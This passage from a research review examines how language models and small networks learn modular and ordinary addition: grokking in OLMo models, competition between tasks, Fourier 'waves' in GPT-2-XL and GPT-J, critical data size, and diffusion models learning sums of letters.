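- The small networks saw each training pair thousands of times, while a language model may go through its text only once or a few times.
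- Text has no complete table of inputs. The same sum can appear as "7 + 5" or "seven and five", so nobody can say exactly what share of a task a model has seen, or be sure that a test question was held out.

### An addition table hidden in ordinary text

In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), from Stanford, Anthropic and other institutions, made up for the missing table by creating one. They picked 100 tokens at random from a language model's vocabulary and gave each a secret number from 0 to 99. Each example had three tokens, two for the numbers and one for their sum modulo 100. Half of the 10,000 pairs went into the training text. A second task used the same format, but its third token indicated whether the first number was smaller than the second.

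The team trained OLMo models, an open family of language models, on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text with these examples mixed in. The models had nominal sizes of 4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters. The examples appeared at rates ranging from about 1,000 per batch to one every ten batches.

On both tasks, larger models could learn when examples appeared less often in training. On modular addition, only the larger models grokked, and only when examples were more frequent. To look for waves, the team averaged each layer's activity over all pairs with the same sum. They counted a wave frequency as present if it held more than twice its even share of the variance, or about 4%. These wave frequencies appeared sooner in larger models and in models that saw more examples, and their number closely tracked held-out accuracy. The results show that the activity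 contained waves, but not that the answers depended on them.

The runs that compared these waves across model sizes used modular addition at the highest frequency in the experiment, more than 3,000 times the frequency used for the same measurement on number comparison. At 1,000 examples per batch, a run of 50,000 batches repeats each training pair about 10,000 times, roughly as many passes as Nanda and colleagues' small transformers needed to generalise. At the lowest frequency, each pair would appear about once. The grokking results therefore show that a model can learn the rule alongside many other tasks, but not that it can do so from only a few repetitions of each example.

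### Why small models kept forgetting

The smallest model, labelled "4 million", has 7 million parameters, which is more than enough to store the answers. Storing 5,000 answers, each with 100 possible values, takes about 33,000 bits. At the storage rate that Song and Ye measured in small transformers, that requires about 42,000 parameters, less than 1% of the model.

Huang and colleagues instead point to competition between tasks as the cause. They analyse a network that learns a mixture of linear tasks through one shared layer of width N. Each task has several features. A feature's strength is the amount by which learning it lowers that task's loss, and its utility is its strength multiplied by the task's frequency. They prove that the best network of width N keeps the N features with the highest utility.

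Suppose 95% of examples come from a common task whose features have strengths 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and 1/25, and the other 5% come from a rare task with one feature of strength 1.

| Feature | Utility |
|---|---|
| Common task, first | 0.95 |
| Common task, second | 0.24 |
| Common task, third | 0.11 |
| Common task, fourth | 0.059 |
| Rare task | 0.050 |
| Common task, fifth | 0.038 |

A network of width 4 could represent the rare feature, but using all its width for the common task lowers its total loss more. A network of width 5 keeps the rare feature as well.

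During training, the narrow network may pick up the rare feature briefly and then lose it. In the simplest case, a single neuron is torn between two tasks. If it has just moved slightly towards the rare one, then G steps on the common task multiply that movement by about

(1 − 2η)^G

where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.01, only 13% is left after 100 steps. In a wider network, the common tasks exert less pull once the network has learned them. The size of their gradient is at most 2√(uδ), where u is their highest utility and δ is the part of their weighted loss that remains. As δ approaches zero, they stop overwriting what the network has learned about the rare task.

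To test this in the linear model, the team withheld the rare task for many steps at a time, then supplied all the missing examples at once, which kept the task's overall frequency the same. Narrow networks learned something from each burst but lost it before the next, while wide networks retained enough to build on.

The language models showed a similar pattern on number comparison. When the team added 100 examples every 100 batches, larger models retained more between additions. To check whether ordinary text disturbed the neurons most involved in the task, the team measured the cosine similarity between the text and task gradients for those neurons, where 0 means the directions are unrelated. It averaged almost exactly 0 in the 1-billion-parameter model (spread 0.02) and 0.10 in the 20-million-parameter model (spread 0.09). A positive average means that the text pushes these neurons in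 a helpful direction on average, so the large swings between batches are better evidence of interference than the average.

This explanation is plausible for modular addition too. In *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, small networks found addition much harder to learn when the training data also included subtraction problems with random answers. However, the OLMo team tested forgetting in language models only on number comparison. The theory also leaves out memorisation of a fixed training set, because its linear model receives new examples at every step. It can explain why a small model fails to retain a rare task, but not why a model that has memorised the training pairs later switches to the rule. Huang and colleagues suggest that memorising helps at first, because a model that remembers examples for longer can accumulate what they have in common.

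More text may not fully make up for a small model. Researchers often fit a language model's loss with the formula

loss = L₀ + A / N^0.46 + B / D^0.51

where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of text, and L₀, A and B are constants. Unlimited text removes the last term but not the second, which is 2.9 times as large for a model with a tenth of the parameters. Huang and colleagues caution that such formulas may not hold that far. They also point out that raising a task's frequency may be a cheaper way to teach it than enlarging the model.

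### Waves in ordinary addition

Pretrained language models also use waves for ordinary addition, where sums don't wrap around. For 15 + 93 = 108, a wave that repeats every 10 numbers can narrow the answer to numbers ending in 8. A very long wave, or a position along a line, can show that the answer is near 108 without fixing the last digit, so the two together identify 108.

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found this division of labour in GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They trained it further on sums of numbers up to 260, written as short questions, and it reached 99.7% accuracy on held-out questions. Its logits contained strong waves with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, as well as much longer ones. The team then removed either the short waves, with periods of up to about 10, or the long ones:

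| Waves removed | From attention | From the neuron layers | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The errors also fit this account. Without long waves in the neuron layers, answers were typically off by 10, 50 or 100, with the last digit correct. Without short waves in attention, they were off by less than 6.

The short waves came from pretraining. When Zhou and colleagues trained the same network on addition from random parameters, it reached only 94.4% accuracy and had no strong short waves. A smaller version, GPT-2-small, reached 54% from random parameters, but 100% with all five seeds when it started with a pretrained model's number codes and all its other parameters were random.

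In modular addition, by contrast, small networks learn waves without pretraining. One possible reason for the difference is that a network can approximate an ordinary sum by placing numbers along a line, so it has less need for waves. A line does not work for modular addition because the largest number and 0 are neighbours.

The evidence is weaker for models whose internals researchers cannot inspect. In the test, every wrong answer from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was off by a multiple of 10, as were 87% of PaLM-2's wrong answers. Zhou and colleagues take this as a hint that these models use waves, but a model that added digit by digit and failed to carry would make the same kind of error.

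### Is it the clock?

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied the pretrained models GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B without further training. They described each number from 0 to 99 by its position along a line and on four circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, so they called the whole shape a generalised helix.

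They tested the description with activation patching, which works like this:

1. Run the model on a sum such as 27 + 15 and record its internal activity at the first number.
2. Run it on a sum with a different first number, such as 64 + 15.
3. Replace the activity at 64 with the activity recorded for 27, and measure how much the logit of 42 rises.
4. Repeat the replacement with the values that the helix formula gives for 27.

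In GPT-J, the recorded activity raised the correct answer's logit by 8.34 on average at the best layer. The helix raised it by 7.21, and a polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no useful effect, so the helix's flexibility alone does not explain its result.

Attention heads in GPT-J, mostly in layers 9 to 14, carry the helices for both numbers to the end of the question. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into logits. Kantamneni and Tegmark also found a helix for the sum in the other two models, and concluded that all three use the clock algorithm.

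The helix for the sum is good evidence that these models add with waves, but it does not show that they use the clock algorithm. The pizza algorithm also produces waves in a + b, so distinguishing the two algorithms would require testing how the logits depend on the difference between a and b. The patching experiments also used only sums that the models got right. GPT-J answered 80.5% of the 10,000 sums correctly and may do something different on the rest.

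These results are weaker evidence about modular arithmetic. The closest task was finding the remainder when a number is divided by 2. Even the recorded activity raised the correct answer's logit by only 0.98 on that task, so there was little effect for the helix to explain. On three other tasks (dividing by 5 and dropping the remainder, multiplying by 1.5, and solving x − a = 0), the helix did worse than a general-purpose summary of the activity with the same number of dimensions.

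Nikankin and colleagues (2024) offer a rival account, arguing that language models do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics in particular neurons, not with one definite algorithm. The two accounts partly overlap, since a neuron that responds whenever the answer is even is both a heuristic and part of a wave with period 2. They differ on whether the neurons together carry out a systematic calculation. Feucht and colleagues (2026) reported in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts. If so, a pretrained model may handle cycles with its ordinary addition and not need a circuit like the one in a small network trained on modular addition.

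### Data thresholds and storage limits

Evidence for a data threshold in language tasks comes from much smaller models. *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* trained transformers with one to six layers from scratch, mainly to judge whether IMDB film reviews and Yelp business reviews were positive. To make the models grok, the team multiplied the starting weights by 10 and used a weak weight decay of 0.01.

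A one-layer network trained on film reviews fitted its training data early, but its test accuracy stayed near 50% for about 350,000 steps before jumping to about 87%. Much of this delay probably came from the experimental setup, because at the learning rate of 0.001, weight decay alone takes about 230,000 steps to undo a tenfold increase in the weights.

The effect of data was more gradual than in modular addition. Networks trained on small shares of the film reviews reached about 67% accuracy, and those trained on more reached about 80%. On Yelp, cutting the training data to a tenth lowered accuracy by only about 5%. The paper defines the critical size as the smallest dataset that reaches a chosen accuracy. Any rising curve has such a point, so finding one doesn't show that networks switch from one solution to another at that size. On a set of 6,500 medical questions, networks showed a similar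 move from slow to fast generalisation, though training was less stable.

The critical dataset size rose with network width on film reviews, whereas *Unified View* found that it fell with width on modular addition. A storage limit could explain the rise, because a larger network can memorise more before it runs out of room. In *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?*, Morris and colleagues (2025) argue that language models have such a limit, and that they start to generalise instead of memorising once they reach it.

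Limited capacity is unlikely to explain the film review results. Each label takes one bit, so at Song and Ye's rate all 21,072 labels would fit in about 27,000 parameters. A single attention layer of the standard width, 128, has more than twice that many. The enlarged starting weights may have affected wide and narrow networks differently, but the experiment does not isolate this effect.

Storage is a much tighter constraint for a language model as a whole. At the same rate, the OLMo model with 1 billion parameters could store about one bit for every 200 tokens in 210 billion tokens of text. It cannot lower its loss much by memorisation alone, so it has to find patterns. It can still memorise a small task within that text, such as half an addition table, so the storage limit for the whole text does not predict whether it will memorise a given task or learn its rule. The critical dataset size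 in circuit efficiency theory concerns that choice, and it depends on which solution can produce the same outputs with a smaller parameter norm, not on whether the answers fit in storage.

### Image generators that learn to add

Networks that produce pictures can also learn the same rule. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it step by step until an image appears. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) used handwritten letters from A to W for the numbers from 0 to 22. Given pictures of two letters, the model had to draw the letter for their sum modulo 23. For example, if the model sees B and D, it should draw E, because 1 + 3 = 4.

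A one-layer transformer was trained on 90% of the pairs, with mirror pairs kept in the same set, so only about 28 of the 276 unordered pairs were held out. With one fixed picture per letter, the model fitted the training pairs first and generalised much later.

The network's internal activity used frequencies 1, 3, 7 and 9. Attention carried waves in a and b separately, and the input to the neurons contained products of those waves. For the cosine of the sum at frequency 1, the two main terms had coefficients of 138,910 and −139,849, which are nearly equal and opposite, as the addition formula requires. Across the four frequencies, the formula explained 87% to 96% of the variance in these signals.

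The model failed to generalise when each letter had 256 different pictures, and making it wider did not help. Adding a layer of neurons before attention raised held-out accuracy to 94%. The extra layer grouped different pictures of the same letter together, so attention received something closer to a symbol. A standard model with two layers also worked. Text poses a similar problem, because a model must recognise different expressions for the same number before it can add them. Huang and colleagues avoided this step by giving each number a single token.

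Kim and colleagues also replaced the half-finished answer with a noisy picture of a wrong letter at different points in a 50-step drawing process. The model could still correct the letter early on, but never did from step 20 onwards. The waves in its activity became less concentrated around the same time, which suggests that the model works out the sum first and then just refines the picture.

### Tested and assumed

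The table compares the account from small networks with the studies of pretrained models described here. "Assumed" means none of these studies tested the claim.

| Claim from small networks | Status in pretrained language models |
|---|---|
| A network can generalise on modular addition after a delay | Observed in the larger OLMo models, with frequent examples |
| Networks add with waves | Tested by removal and patching for ordinary addition, but only measured for modular addition |
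| Other tasks can crowd out a rule | Tested across sizes and frequencies, with forgetting studied only on number comparison |
| A larger share of the table brings generalisation sooner | Assumed, since all OLMo models trained on half the table |
| Memorising gets more expensive with more examples, while the rule does not | Assumed |
| Weight decay favours the rule over the list | Assumed |
| Accuracy jumps when the stored answers fade | Assumed |

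The OLMo set-up could test several of these assumptions. One experiment would vary the number of different pairs in the text while keeping the number of examples per batch the same. This would separate the effect of the share of the addition table seen in training from the effect of how often the task appears. Huang and colleagues varied how often the task appeared but not the share of the table. Repeating the experiment at several strengths of weight decay would show whether weight decay still matters when nearly all of a model's training is on something else.
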